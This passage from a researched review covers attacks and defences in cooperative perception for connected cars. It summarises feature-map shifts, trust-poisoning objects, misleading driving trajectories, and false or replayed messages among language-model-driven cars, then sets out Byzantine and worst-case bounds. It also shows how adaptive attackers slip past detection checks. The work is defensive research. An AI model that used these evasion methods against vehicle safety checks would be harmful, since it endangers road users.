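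A different problem for defences that compare features is that an attack may change too little of the feature map to stand out. One such defence gives each car a trust score based on how much its whole map differs from the others. The shift changes around 50 of the map's roughly 140,000 locations. In the tests, the average score fell from 0.509 to 0.494, too little to affect the result.

A half-metre shift in a neighbouring car's apparent position can matter because a car's software estimates movement from successive positions. If the neighbour appears to move half a metre sideways within three frames, or 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 metres per second. A simple forecast that continues this movement for two seconds puts the car 3.3 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane. In the experiments, shifts of up to half a metre led to a tracking error of about 1.4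 metres, which typically led to a prediction error of 3 to 5 metres.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested the attack on recorded traffic. They called a result dangerous if the neighbouring car's predicted path came within 3 metres of the victim. In simulated recordings, this happened in 19% to 50% of cases, depending on the perception model and on what the attacker knew about the prediction software. In recordings from real vehicles, it happened in 7% to 11% of cases.

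They then ran the attack in CARLA, where the victim reacted to what it perceived. When the attacker shifted a car in the next lane towards the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and lost about half its speed within a second on average. When the attacker shifted a stopped car out of the lane it was partly blocking, the victim braked later in 4 of 10 runs, which raised the risk of a collision. In the worst run, it was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

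The percentages are rough because there were so few runs, with 95% confidence intervals of about 47% to 91% for the false braking and 17% to 69% for the late braking. The simulation also contained only two connected cars, the victim and the attacker, so no honest third car could correct the error. It still shows that a shift too small for existing checks to catch can change how a complete driving program behaves.

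In the tests on recorded traffic, existing defences detected at most about 13% of the attacks. The researchers' own defence compares features only around objects close to the car's planned path, so the rest of the map doesn't dilute the difference. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated recordings and about half in real ones, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also flagged all 22 runs in CARLA.

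That result depends partly on how the attack works. The attacker amplifies the false features, usually by a factor of two or three, to outweigh those from honest cars, and the defence mainly detects this amplification. In single-frame tests without amplification, the defence caught only 9% to 15% of attacks, although those attacks also moved the target less reliably. An attacker who knows the defence could look for a level of amplification in between.

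E could avoid much of the problem by ignoring other cars' data about anything it sees well itself. Zhang, Zhang and Mao regard this as an open problem, because E would have to decide reliably when its own view is good enough without missing the hidden pedestrian that shared data is meant to reveal.

### Turning the defence against an honest car

More sensitive checks can themselves be exploited, because they assume that a car whose report differs from the others is probably faulty or malicious. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, exploited this assumption with a physical object that lidar software detects from some directions but not others. One of their designs is a hollow structure with parallel panels, which lets laser pulses through from one side and reflects them from another.

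Suppose somebody puts such an object near the crossing, where A, C and E detect it but B doesn't. Nobody has broken into any of the four cars, and they all report what they detect. E's defence finds that B disagrees with the majority, lowers B's trust score and may stop using its data. If it does, and a delivery truck then blocks A's view behind the real van, E ignores the only car that can report the pedestrian.

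In tests on one simulated and one real-world dataset, the attack made defences flag or suppress the honest car it targeted in up to 87.76% of scenarios. Losing that car's data lowered average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by up to 6 percentage points. The loss can be larger than this average in a place that only the excluded car could see. Tests with full-size prototypes and 3D-printed miniatures confirmed that the objects affect lidar as intended. To design the object, the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the perception model and the defence. The researchers did not run the whole attack on moving cars.

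They also proposed a partial remedy: each car marks the places where its own perception is doubtful, and the others ignore those places when they calculate trust. This reduced the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%, depending on the setting. But a car can also mark a place as doubtful to hide false data, so the designer has to weigh the risk of missing attackers against the risk of excluding honest cars. Liu and colleagues found the same conflict in the defences they tested, where the sensitivity that catches subtle false data also exposes honest cars to this attack.

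### Misleading another car by the way one drives

An attacker can influence E's forecasts without sending it any data. E predicts where other cars will go from how they have moved so far, so anyone who drives near E controls part of that evidence. If B rolls forward half a metre in the side street, E may predict that B is about to pull out, and E may brake. It is more dangerous the other way round, because B could move in a way that makes E expect it to wait, and then pull out.

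*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes early work showing that an adversary could drive a real vehicle along a path designed to make the victim mispredict its movement and make an unsafe decision. It also describes later work that made the paths look more natural and found some that mislead several prediction models, without knowledge of the models' internals. *DTP-Attack* (2026) also works without such knowledge. It looks for misleading paths close to ordinary ones, on the reasoning that a car can drive them.

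*Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) requires the whole path, including the part after the prediction, to remain consistent with what the driver was originally doing, because a misleading path is of little use if the car has to behave absurdly afterwards. One of its attacks makes slight changes that lead to a collision while the prediction model still forecasts a harmless path.

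The defences against false messages don't help here. There may be no message to sign, and if E compares its view with those of A, C and D, they will all confirm B's movement because it is real. However, according to the review, the misleading car must be close to the victim and interacting with it for the error to cause a collision or hard braking. Its driver also risks their own car and may appear in the victim's camera recordings.

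There is less evidence that this attack works on the road than that it affects prediction models. In the first physical demonstration that the review describes, researchers placed objects around a parked car. The objects caused lidar errors that misled the victim vehicle's prediction, and the vehicle braked hard to give way to the parked car. This shows that a false prediction can cause a real manoeuvre, but the researchers produced the prediction through perception errors, not through a driver's choice of path.

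### Cars that cooperate in ordinary language

Some researchers want cars to exchange sentences instead of lidar points or bounding boxes. Sentences take up little bandwidth, work between cars of different makes, and can express things that a box can't, such as that a pedestrian seems hesitant. But an attacker can easily write a false sentence that is hard for other cars to check.

*SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system in 32 CARLA scenarios, each with four cars controlled by language models. It distinguishes four attack surfaces: an attacker can block messages, delay them or repeat old ones, change their content, or invent senders that appear to confirm a lie. The certificates described earlier should keep outsiders from inventing senders, but an insider with several valid certificates might be able to use them at the same time to pose as several senders.

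The driving score in the table combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors. The last two columns show results without the defence.

| Condition | Driving score | Score with defence | Route completed | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without an attack | 55.9 | – | 72.1% | 0.51 |
| No cooperation | 34.7 | – | 55.7% | 1.04 |
| Blocked messages | 39.6 | – | 58.0% | 1.49 |
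| Delayed or repeated messages | 42.3 | 46.3 | 58.1% | 0.58 |
| False content | 30.3 | 51.3 | 42.6% | 0.55 |
| False content with invented senders | 35.1 | 52.6 | 49.3% | 0.72 |

Cars that received messages with false content scored lower than cars that didn't communicate at all. In these scenarios, most of the loss came from cars getting stuck and not completing their routes, while collisions with vehicles hardly increased. Blocked messages led to the most collisions, more than driving without cooperation. This may be because a car that receives only some of the messages has a misleading picture of the traffic, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

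The defence uses language models to check each message for harmful content, for consistency with what the receiving car perceives, and for consistency with other cars' messages and the sender's earlier ones. It worked much better against false content than against delayed or repeated messages, with F1 scores of 62% and 33%. The F1 score reflects both missed attackers and false accusations, and a perfect detector would score 100%. A delayed or repeated message was true when its sender wrote it, so its text contains little evidence of the attack.

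At the crossing, E cannot check every message against its own perception. If A writes that the road behind the van is clear, E cannot see that stretch of road to check the claim, and only B's message can contradict it.

The defence may also be too slow. The simulator paused until every model had answered, so the scores don't reflect the delay. The defence took 0.98 seconds with GPT-4.1, the model used in the main tests, while Gao and colleagues put the real-time requirement at 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. Smaller versions of GPT-4.1 were unreliable, and the fastest accurate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, still took 0.74 seconds. Newer models may do better. When E receives a report at 25 metres, it has one second, or 10 metres of travel, before it must react. The defence would use almost all of that time with GPT-4.1, and with Claude Sonnet 4, which took 3.1 seconds, E would reach the pedestrian before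 the check had finished.

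## Worst-case adversaries and how many vehicles may lie

A detection rate measures how well a defence performed against the attacks researchers tried, but a real attacker can try others. Some threat models therefore rely on a worst-case guarantee, a proof that a property holds whatever the attacker does within stated limits. When cars share what they perceive, one of the most important limits is how many of them may lie.

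### What a worst-case guarantee covers

Let *S* be the set of all behaviours that the threat model allows the adversary. A worst-case guarantee of a property *P* has this form:

*For every behaviour s in S, P holds*

The statement contains no probabilities. A single behaviour in *S* that breaks the property refutes the guarantee, even if nobody is likely to try it, and behaviours outside *S* don't affect it.

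The safety property here is that E stops before it reaches the pedestrian. If E drives at 10 metres per second and brakes when any car reports a person behind the van, it stops in time as long as the attacker controls at most one of A and B and can't block the other's report. If E instead slows to 8 metres per second beside the van, it stops in time even if all four other cars lie. The guarantee is stronger at the lower speed because it holds against every attack that the faster car withstands and many more.

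A weak assumption rules out little. The slower car's guarantee is stronger because it needs no assumption about the other cars' honesty, which is the weakest assumption possible. If *S* lies inside a larger set *S′*, a guarantee for *S′* also covers *S*, but not the other way round. If two sets only overlap, neither guarantee is stronger than the other.

A guarantee also covers only the property it names. The single-report rule, for instance, doesn't prevent false stops. Both versions of E rely on working brakes and on sensors that detect the pedestrian at 12 metres.

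An average-case analysis weights each behaviour by how often it occurs. If cars A and B each miss a pedestrian in 1% of cases, independently of each other, both miss in 1 case in 10,000, which a designer might accept. An attacker who controls both cars can make them miss every time. For this reason, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, reject the common control-engineering assumptions that interference follows a known probability distribution or stays below a known size.

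TARA's feasibility ratings also rest on estimates. Chattopadhyay and Lam (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle*, likewise want designers to estimate an attack's likelihood from the adversary's capabilities and willingness to invest in it. Such estimates help a company decide what to fix first, but they depend on guesses about people. A worst-case guarantee avoids those guesses, but E then has to slow down beside every parked van, even though hardly any of them will be part of an attack.

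### Three ways to limit the attacker

Without any limits on the attacker, almost no guarantee would hold. Researchers often use one of these three:

| Limit | What the attacker can do | What the attacker can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Dolev–Yao model | Read, block, replay and invent messages on the network | Break the cryptography |
| Size of a perturbation | Alter data in any way up to a maximum *ε* | Make a larger change |
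| Number of liars, *f* | Make *f* participants behave in any way at all | Control any more participants |

The Dolev–Yao attacker, named after the two computer scientists who described it in 1983, controls the whole network. At the crossing, this attacker can delete every report from A and B but can't sign a new one in B's name. If E keeps its speed until somebody reports a pedestrian, the attacker can defeat E by deleting the reports. E can avoid this by keeping its speed only after receiving a fresh, signed report that the space is empty, because deleting messages then only slows E down.

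Chattopadhyay and Lam call such a strong attacker unrealistic and point to models that experiments have validated. That objection is weaker for blocking messages, which a radio jammer can do without understanding them. A more serious limitation is that the model's guarantees don't help if B signs a false message.

Researchers limit how much an attacker can change the feature maps that cars exchange, as they do with adversarial images. In *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026) let each number in the map change by at most 1.0 and confine attacks on a particular object to a square of 5 by 5 metres.

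This limit is hard to justify for a compromised car, whose software can send any numbers. E can reject values outside the normal range, but it can't measure how much A's map differs from the true one, because it never receives the true one. A guarantee against small changes therefore covers only attackers who choose to keep their changes small.

A threat model can limit the number of lying vehicles without assuming anything about what they send. This limit leads to two results about how many liars a group can tolerate, one for reaching agreement and one for finding the truth.

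### Agreement among participants who may lie

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals who have surrounded a city and can communicate only by messenger. They need a common plan, but some of them are traitors. In a computer system the generals are processors, and a traitor may be faulty rather than malicious. Lamport and colleagues break the task down into one sender at a time, with two conditions:

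- All honest receivers settle on the same message.
- If the sender is honest, they settle on the message it sent.

If messages are unsigned, three participants can't meet these conditions when one of them may lie. Suppose B reports to A and E, which then ask each other what B said. B tells E "pedestrian", but A tells E that B said "empty". Either A is lying about B's report, or B told the two cars different things and A is repeating what it heard. E receives the same messages in both cases.

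If B is honest, E has to accept "pedestrian". Since E can't tell the cases apart, it has to accept "pedestrian" in both. By the same reasoning, A has to accept "empty" whenever B says so. So when B is the liar, the two honest cars accept different messages, which breaks the first condition. Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments of this kind often mislead, and refer to a rigorous proof in an earlier paper.

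The result for larger groups follows from the one for three. Suppose some procedure let 3*f* participants cope with *f* liars. Three computers could then each imitate *f* of the participants. If one computer were a traitor, at most *f* of the imitated participants would lie, so the procedure would work and the three computers would reach agreement. Since that is impossible, no such procedure exists, and a group of *n* participants needs

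*n ≥ 3f + 1*

Four participants can reach agreement even if one of them lies. The sender reports to the other three, who tell one another what they heard, and each receiver takes the majority of the three versions. If the sender is honest, at most one version is false, so the majority is correct. If the sender is the liar, the three receivers are all honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same result. The threshold is the same for approximate agreement, so cars need just as many participants even if they only have to agree roughly on a position.

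Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages allow agreement with any number of liars. If B signs one report for A and a contradictory one for E, and the two cars exchange them, both can prove that B lied. Cars already sign their V2X messages, so the 3*f* + 1 threshold applies to them mainly when they pass on information without the original signature, as when A restates B's report in a new message.

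Resilient consensus, which means agreement despite liars, depends on the paths between participants as well as the number of participants, because liars can also exploit gaps in the network. Without signatures, the 1982 method requires every participant to have 3*f* neighbours from which separate paths lead to everyone else. In a group of 3*f* + 1, everyone must therefore be able to reach everyone else directly. With signatures, the honest participants only need to be able to reach one another without passing through a liar. If buildings block B's signal to E and only C can relay it, a dishonest C can't alter B's signed report but can suppress it.

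Agreement also takes time, because coping with *f* liars requires messages to pass through up to *f* + 1 steps. The cars also need synchronised clocks and a limit on message delay to notice a missing message. With one possible liar and an assumed tenth of a second per step, E travels 2 metres before the procedure ends.

### Recovering the truth from corrupted sensors

Even perfect agreement among vehicles can't establish whether a pedestrian is there. Lamport and colleagues note that their method ensures all honest processors use the same value from a faulty input device, even if that value is meaningless.

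Fawzi and colleagues asked when a receiver can work out the true state of a system although some of its sensors are corrupted. They studied linear systems, here written as

*x(t + 1) = Mx(t)*

*y(t) = Hx(t) + e(t)*

The state *x* might contain positions and speeds. *M* describes how it changes from one step to the next, *H* describes what the sensors measure, *y* contains their readings, and *e* is what the attacker adds to them. *e* is always zero for an uncorrupted sensor and can be any number for a corrupted one. The attacker controls the same sensors throughout, at most *q* of them. Fawzi and colleagues defend the assumption that these sensors stay the same by arguing that taking control of a sensor is much slower than making an estimate, and that an attacker has no reason to give up a sensor it controls.

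They proved that a receiver can recover the state if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors. Suppose instead that two states produce different readings on only 2*q* sensors, and divide these sensors into two groups of *q*. The attacker corrupts one group so that its readings match the false state, while the other group reports the true one. The receiver would get identical readings if the false state were true and the attacker had corrupted the other group, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart.

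If the states differ on more than 2*q* sensors, the attacker can't make the readings consistent with both. At most *q* sensors are lying under each explanation, so at least one sensor that distinguishes the states is honest under both, and its reading can't match both states.

A system with *p* sensors can't have more than *p* that reveal a difference, so *q* must be smaller than *p*/2. Once half the sensors are corrupted, the receiver can't be sure of the state. The limit is lower if some sensors can't detect the difference.

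### One liar among the five cars

The five cars at the crossing can't cope with one liar among them, even though they satisfy both *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 (5 is more than 4) and the simple version of the sensor limit (1 is less than half of 5).

Only A and B can see behind the van. C, D and E detect the same thing whether or not a pedestrian is there, so the two possible states differ on only two sensors. The condition requires them to differ on more than 2*q* sensors, and with one liar 2*q* is 2. If A reports an empty road and B reports a pedestrian, all the honest cars can agree on what A and B reported and still not know which is right. The pedestrian isn't a linear system, but the argument about swapping the two groups of sensors doesn't depend on linearity.

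For a hidden place, the number that matters is therefore how many cars have a view of it. With one liar among those cars, E's position is as follows:

| Cars with a view | Reports E receives | What E can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One false | Nothing contradicts the lie |
| 2 | One true, one false | One report is wrong, but E can't tell which |
| 3 | Two true, one false | The majority is right |

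More generally, *f* + 1 cars with a view ensure that E receives at least one true report, provided the honest cars' detectors work and their messages arrive. That is enough if E brakes on any report. E needs 2*f* + 1 such cars to find out which report is true.

E can't become the third witness and outvote A until it is too close to stop from 10 metres per second. Watching for longer doesn't help, because a liar can repeat the same lie in every frame. Only another car with a view of the space would add new evidence.

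The limit *f* has to include faulty detectors and compromised links as well as deliberate liars. If B's detector misses the pedestrian, the effect on the count is the same as if B had lied. Fawzi and colleagues point out that their corrupted sensor could equally be an uncorrupted one with a compromised communication link. A threat model that allows one malicious car, one faulty detector and one corrupted link at the same time needs *f* = 3, and E would need seven cars with a view to be sure of the truth.

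Liars can also claim a view they don't have. If C and D both report that the space behind the van is empty, E has two false reports to weigh against the two honest ones from A and B. E could reject the false ones by working out that the van blocks C's and D's view, but only if it knows where those cars are. If it takes their positions from their own messages, C and D can also lie about where they are.

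### A defence that trusts no vehicle

Many defences assume that the ego vehicle's own perception is reliable and compare the other cars' data with it. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its attacker can't break into the ego vehicle's software but can distort the vehicle's feature map, for example by firing laser pulses at its lidar. The proposed defence instead checks how the list of detected objects changes over time. A scene changes little between one lidar frame and the next, so a sudden large change in the list suggests an attack.

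The defence measures the change with the Jaccard similarity. If the previous frame contains *a* objects, the current frame contains *b*, and *m* of them match, then

*similarity = m/(a + b − m)*

The score ranges from 0 for two lists with no matches to 1 for two identical lists. The average was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. Yu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.35.

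When the similarity falls below the threshold, the defence divides the cars into two groups. It combines each group's data separately and compares both results with the last good frame. If a group passes, every car in it gets a credit. A group that contains a liar should fail, so liars should never earn credits.

Suppose A is the only liar at the crossing. If the groups in the first frame are A and E, and B, C and D, then B, C and D each get a credit. If the groups in the second frame are A and C, and B, D and E, then B, D and E each get a credit. After two frames, A is the only car without a credit.

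The credits also indicate how many liars there are. Each of *n* cars can be in a randomly chosen group or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups, or 2ⁿ − 1 without the empty one. If *k* cars lie, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1 of these groups contain only honest cars. The probability of picking one of them is

*P = (2ⁿ⁻ᵏ − 1)/(2ⁿ − 1) ≈ 1/2ᵏ*

With five cars and one liar, 15 of the 31 groups contain no liar, a share of 0.484. Yu and colleagues compared the formula with the share they observed when they divided five cars at random. The last column converts the observed share into an estimated number of liars, log₂(1/share).

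| Liars among five cars | Exact probability | Approximation | Observed share | Estimated liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.491 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.226 | 0.250 | 0.258 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.103 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 4.5 |

Random division took 21 to 40 frames to produce these shares. To speed this up, the defence keeps an estimate of the number of liars, puts that many of the most suspicious cars in one group and puts the rest in the other. If the estimate is too low, a liar remains among the rest, so both groups fail and the defence raises the estimate. If the estimate is too high, the rest pass and the defence lowers it. Yu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true number if the defence rounds it down when forming the groups. The proof assumes that a group fails whenever it contains a liar.

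In tests with five cars from the simulated dataset V2X-Sim, the defence identified every malicious car, even when four of the five were malicious. With the standard settings, this took between two and five frames on average. The defence wrongly flagged honest cars in 6% of cases when two of the five were malicious, and never with the other numbers of malicious cars. It needed 2.5 extra checks per frame on average, compared with 6.7 and 7.1 for two earlier defences.

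With two malicious cars and one common perception model, the strongest of the three attacks lowered average precision from 80.7% to 10.7%, and the defence raised it to 71.9%. A car without shared data reached 56.4%, so cooperation was still worthwhile. Across the three attacks, the defence restored 79.4% to 86.9% of the lost precision. The paper's abstract gives these figures as a share of the precision before the attack, which doesn't match its results.

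The defence is much slower in larger groups. Its estimate took about 100 frames to settle with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20. At an assumed ten frames per second, E could travel 500 metres before the larger group's estimate settled. Meanwhile, the defence uses the cars that have already earned credits, so E isn't necessarily unprotected.

### What the defence still assumes

A defence that copes with four liars among five cars seems to contradict the rule that a receiver can't find the truth once half its sensors are corrupted. It doesn't, because Yu and colleagues replace the honest majority with other assumptions:

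- The first frame is entirely correct.
- The attacker chooses the malicious cars before the attack and doesn't change them.
- At least one car is honest.
- An attack visibly changes the list of objects between frames.

This defence therefore allows more liars than a majority vote does, but it is more limited in other respects, so neither guarantee includes the other.

The method assumes that the first frame is uncorrupted, instead of assuming that a particular vehicle is honest. This is hard to justify for E, which first meets A and B on its way to the crossing. E judges everyone else's data against its first frame, so if A's false data has already corrupted that frame, honest cars could fail the comparison because their data is correct. This follows from how the method works, but Yu and colleagues did not test it.

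A fixed set of malicious cars is plausible for a few seconds, but less so over a longer trip. Cars join and leave the group, and an attacker could let a car behave honestly until it has earned credits. The defence identified all the attackers even when they attacked only in every third or every fifth frame, but the same cars were malicious throughout those tests.

The assumption about visible changes is the most important one for the pedestrian. Suppose E's list contains ten objects and A's data removes only the pedestrian. Nine objects still match, so the similarity is

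*9/(10 + 9 − 9) = 0.9*

This similarity is above the normal average of 0.8 and far above the alarm threshold. By the same formula, an attacker who removed six of the ten objects at once would leave a similarity of 0.4. These are calculations from the published formula and threshold, not experimental results, but they suggest that the defence would miss the attack that matters most at the crossing.

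Slow, small shifts should be even harder to detect, although this too is an inference rather than a finding. If A moves a car's apparent position by a few centimetres per frame, the old and new boxes still overlap and count as a match. Each altered frame becomes the reference for the next, so the error can grow without a sudden change. Yu and colleagues did not test the half-metre shifts described earlier.

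They accept that mild attacks can pass the check because, in their view, an attack that leaves the similarity high has not significantly affected perception. That may be true of the list as a whole, but a single missing object can be a person in E's path.

*All Vehicles Can Lie* tested three standard attacks, PGD, BIM and C&W, which aim to cause as many detection errors as possible. In *GLST*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted false detections on a different simulated dataset and found 0.87 per frame without an attack, about 30 with PGD and 321 with BIM. Pretend Benign, a stealthier attack, caused only 2.65 false detections per frame but still lowered average precision from 0.91 to 0.37. The perfect identification rate in *All Vehicles Can Lie* was therefore measured on attacks that are unusually easy to notice.

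### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence works can look for behaviours that it misses. Unlike a detection rate measured with a fixed set of attacks, a worst-case guarantee automatically includes such attackers, because it covers everything in *S*.

Tao and colleagues demonstrated the difference on the occupancy check described in the previous section, in which cars share maps of free, occupied and unknown space to expose liars. Their attacker controls one participating car and receives the same maps as the others. It uses a neural network to predict from these maps where the honest cars will have poor or conflicting views two frames later, then invents an object there.

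The table gives the share of attacks that the check stopped. The earlier attack came from the researchers who developed the check and has no systematic method for choosing its place and time.

| Attack | Earlier attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 83.5% | 32.0% |
| Invented object, extended over three frames | 100% | 63.2% |
| Removed object | 90.1% | 78.2% |
| Removed object, extended over three frames | 98.0% | 84.2% |

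The paper's headline figure, a 62% reduction in the defence's success, is the relative fall from 83.5% to 32.0%. It applies only to invented objects and this one defence. Adaptation helps an attacker much less in hiding an object, because the attacker can't choose where the object is. When Tao and colleagues widened the zone in which the attacker could look for a place to put an invented object from 15 to 50 metres, the check's success rate fell from 40.2% to 14.8%.

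At the crossing, an adaptive attacker is therefore more likely to stop E by inventing a pedestrian than to hide a real one. If B can see behind the van, A has to invent the pedestrian somewhere else that no honest car can check. If B has left, A can use the space behind the van.

The check stopped 15.1% of the adaptive attacks with one honest car, 32.0% with two and 36.2% with three. Tao and colleagues write that the honest cars' joint coverage limits what the attack can achieve. This fits the counting argument, in which a liar's power to mislead others about a place depends on how many honest cars can see it. All of these tests used simulated traffic.

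They also tested three defences that compare whole lists of detections. These stopped only 12% to 18% of the earlier attacks with invented objects, apparently because a single false object changes the list too little to stand out. Adaptation made little difference. Yu and colleagues' check also compares whole lists, though it uses the previous frame's list rather than another car's. The three defences' poor results therefore lend some support to the calculation that this check would fail to detect a single missing pedestrian.

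Possible countermeasures include adding noise to the shared maps or varying what each car shares, so that an attacker can't easily find the gaps. Tao and colleagues expect both to make shared perception less accurate. They did not test how well either would work.

### Several attackers at once

Defences that work against one malicious car can fail against two. He et al. compared three defences against the Pretend Benign attack with one to four malicious cars. The table shows average precision, which was 0.91 without an attack.

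| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| ROBOSAC | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| LUCIA | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| GLST | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

LUCIA was the best defence against a single attacker but almost useless against two. It gives a car a lower trust score the more its features differ from those of the other cars. A single attacker stands out, but two attackers that use the same method produce similar features and make each other look normal. With two attackers, the average trust score was 0.68 for honest cars and 0.62 for malicious ones, too close to tell the two groups apart.

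GLST, the researchers' own defence, combines three comparisons: how much a car's whole feature map differs from the others, how much it differs in places that matter for detection, and whether its pattern there resembles the ego vehicle's. In the same test, honest cars scored 0.32 on average and malicious ones 0.02. ROBOSAC looks for a group of cars whose combined detections agree with the ego vehicle's. It did better against two attackers than against one, for no obvious reason, which suggests that small differences in the table deserve little weight.

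GLST assumes that the ego vehicle is honest and its view is a sound reference, an assumption Yu and colleagues reject. This could be a disadvantage at the crossing, where E can't see behind the van. B's features there should differ from E's because B has detected the pedestrian, so GLST might assign B less trust for supplying the information E lacks. The published tests don't settle this because they measure average precision over whole scenes.

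The attackers in these tests also work independently, each optimising its own false data, although the paper sometimes calls them coordinated. Attackers who plan together can do everything that independent ones can and more, so they form a larger set *S*, and the figures for GLST don't extend to them. In a coordinated pair, for example, one car could hide the pedestrian while the other casts doubt on B.

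If the two liars are A and B, comparing reports cannot reveal the pedestrian before E's own sensors detect them. A threat model for the crossing therefore has to justify its limit on liars among the cars that can see behind the van, however many honest cars are queuing behind E. This is difficult when several of the cars with that view run the same software, because one flaw could make them all lie.

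## Worst-case assumptions about how other vehicles move

A car can endanger E by the way it moves, without sending it any message. It might brake hard in front of E, swerve into E's lane or pull out of the side street. E's planner can predict each car's most likely path and keep clear of it, but this can fail when a car does something unlikely. A worst-case guarantee has to cover unlikely motions too, and the difficulty is deciding which ones to include.

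### Every position a car could reach

The reachable set of a car contains every state (position, speed and heading) that the car could be in at a given time. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, used such sets to check whether an automated car's path was safe, and demonstrated the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. In simplified form, the definition is

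*R(t) = {x(t; x₀, u) : x₀ ∈ X₀, u ∈ U}*

*X₀* contains all the states the car may be in now, given the error in E's measurements. *U* contains all the ways of steering, accelerating and braking that the analyst allows, and *x(t; x₀, u)* is the car's state at time *t* if it starts in state *x₀* and drives according to *u*. If the area E will occupy never overlaps the area another car could occupy at the same moment, no allowed motion leads to a collision.

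Suppose E knows another car's position and velocity exactly, and the car can accelerate by at most *a* in any direction. After *t* seconds, the car must be within ½*at*² of where it would have been at constant velocity. With *a* = 8 metres per second squared, this distance is 1 metre after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 36 metres after three.

Traffic rules make the sets smaller. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, assume by default that cars don't reverse, don't use lanes meant for oncoming traffic and don't exceed the speed limit by more than 20%. They also account for engines accelerating a car less strongly at higher speeds. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second where the limit is 50 km/h, physical limits alone place it between 4 and 36 metres ahead after two seconds, and up to 16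 metres to either side. The default assumptions narrow this to between about 6 and 28 metres ahead, in a lane that runs in the car's direction.

The planner computes a set of positions for each group of assumptions and keeps only the positions found in every set. This is safe because each set contains every acceptable motion, so their overlap does too.

In Koschi and Althoff's method, the planner places a phantom road user wherever somebody could emerge from outside E's field of view, and treats it as real. A phantom pedestrian can face any direction and move at up to 2 metres per second. At the crossing, the planner would place one at the edge of the van, and E would have to slow down until it could stop in time. The rule that E drives at 8 metres per second beside the van has the same effect.

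### Always keeping a way out

Reachable sets grow so fast that they can eventually cover the whole road. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, therefore verify only a short stretch of the path at a time and always attach a fallback manoeuvre to it. The car repeats the following cycle as it drives:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, often on the assumption that the other cars will keep their speed.
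2. A separate safety layer calculates where the other road users could be.
3. The layer takes the first part of the proposed path and adds a fallback, such as braking to a stop or moving onto the hard shoulder.
4. If the combined path overlaps none of the sets, the car drives the first part and the cycle starts again.
5. If the layer can't verify a new path in time, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle.

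The old fallback is still safe at that point because it was verified against everything the other cars could do, including what they have done since. A car that starts with a verified path will therefore always have one.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the ordinary planner works. Pek and colleagues present this as a way to use machine-learning planners, which are hard to certify. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets and fallbacks to check a large language model's driving decisions. If an attacker misleads the planner, the safety layer could also stop the planner from steering E into another car.

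It offers no such protection against false perception, because it relies on the list of detected objects. Koschi and Althoff define the field of view as the area in which the car is guaranteed to detect every road user. If E treats A's report of an empty space as an extension of its own view, it no longer assumes the phantom behind the van, so a false report from A is enough to remove the protection.

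Koschi and Althoff tested whether the sets leave enough room to drive by running their prediction software in a BMW on four 17-kilometre drives in and around Munich in March 2019. They did not yet have official approval to let the system drive, so they calculated its paths afterwards from the recordings. The system failed to find a new safe path in only a few situations. In one, the software had no right-of-way information, so it had to allow for an oncoming vehicle crossing the BMW's lane. This is good evidence that the method is practical when it assumes that others obey traffic rules, although the car never drove the paths.

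In the recordings, the software had to raise its limit on acceleration for 6.9% of pedestrians and 0.03% of motor vehicles, and its limit on speed for 5.8% of pedestrians. Koschi and Althoff attribute most violations of the assumptions to measurement errors and incomplete maps, but some were real. A limit of 2 metres per second is a fast walk, so the child who ran into the road in Santa Monica would probably have exceeded it.

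When a road user violates an assumption, the software stops applying it to that road user. According to *SPOT*, the paper describing the CommonRoad group's prediction tool, this enlarges the area the road user is predicted to occupy and leaves the autonomous vehicle less room. Dropping the assumption protects the vehicle from a driver who continues to misbehave, but the vehicle may have no time to adjust if the first violation is a sudden swerve from the next lane.

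### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

No car can rule out every collision. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. The surrounded car cannot stop the others from driving into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay off the road.

The three researchers, from the driving-technology company Mobileye, instead proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. A car that follows RSS should never cause an accident and should be able to compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It must not hit the car ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor. It must also avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

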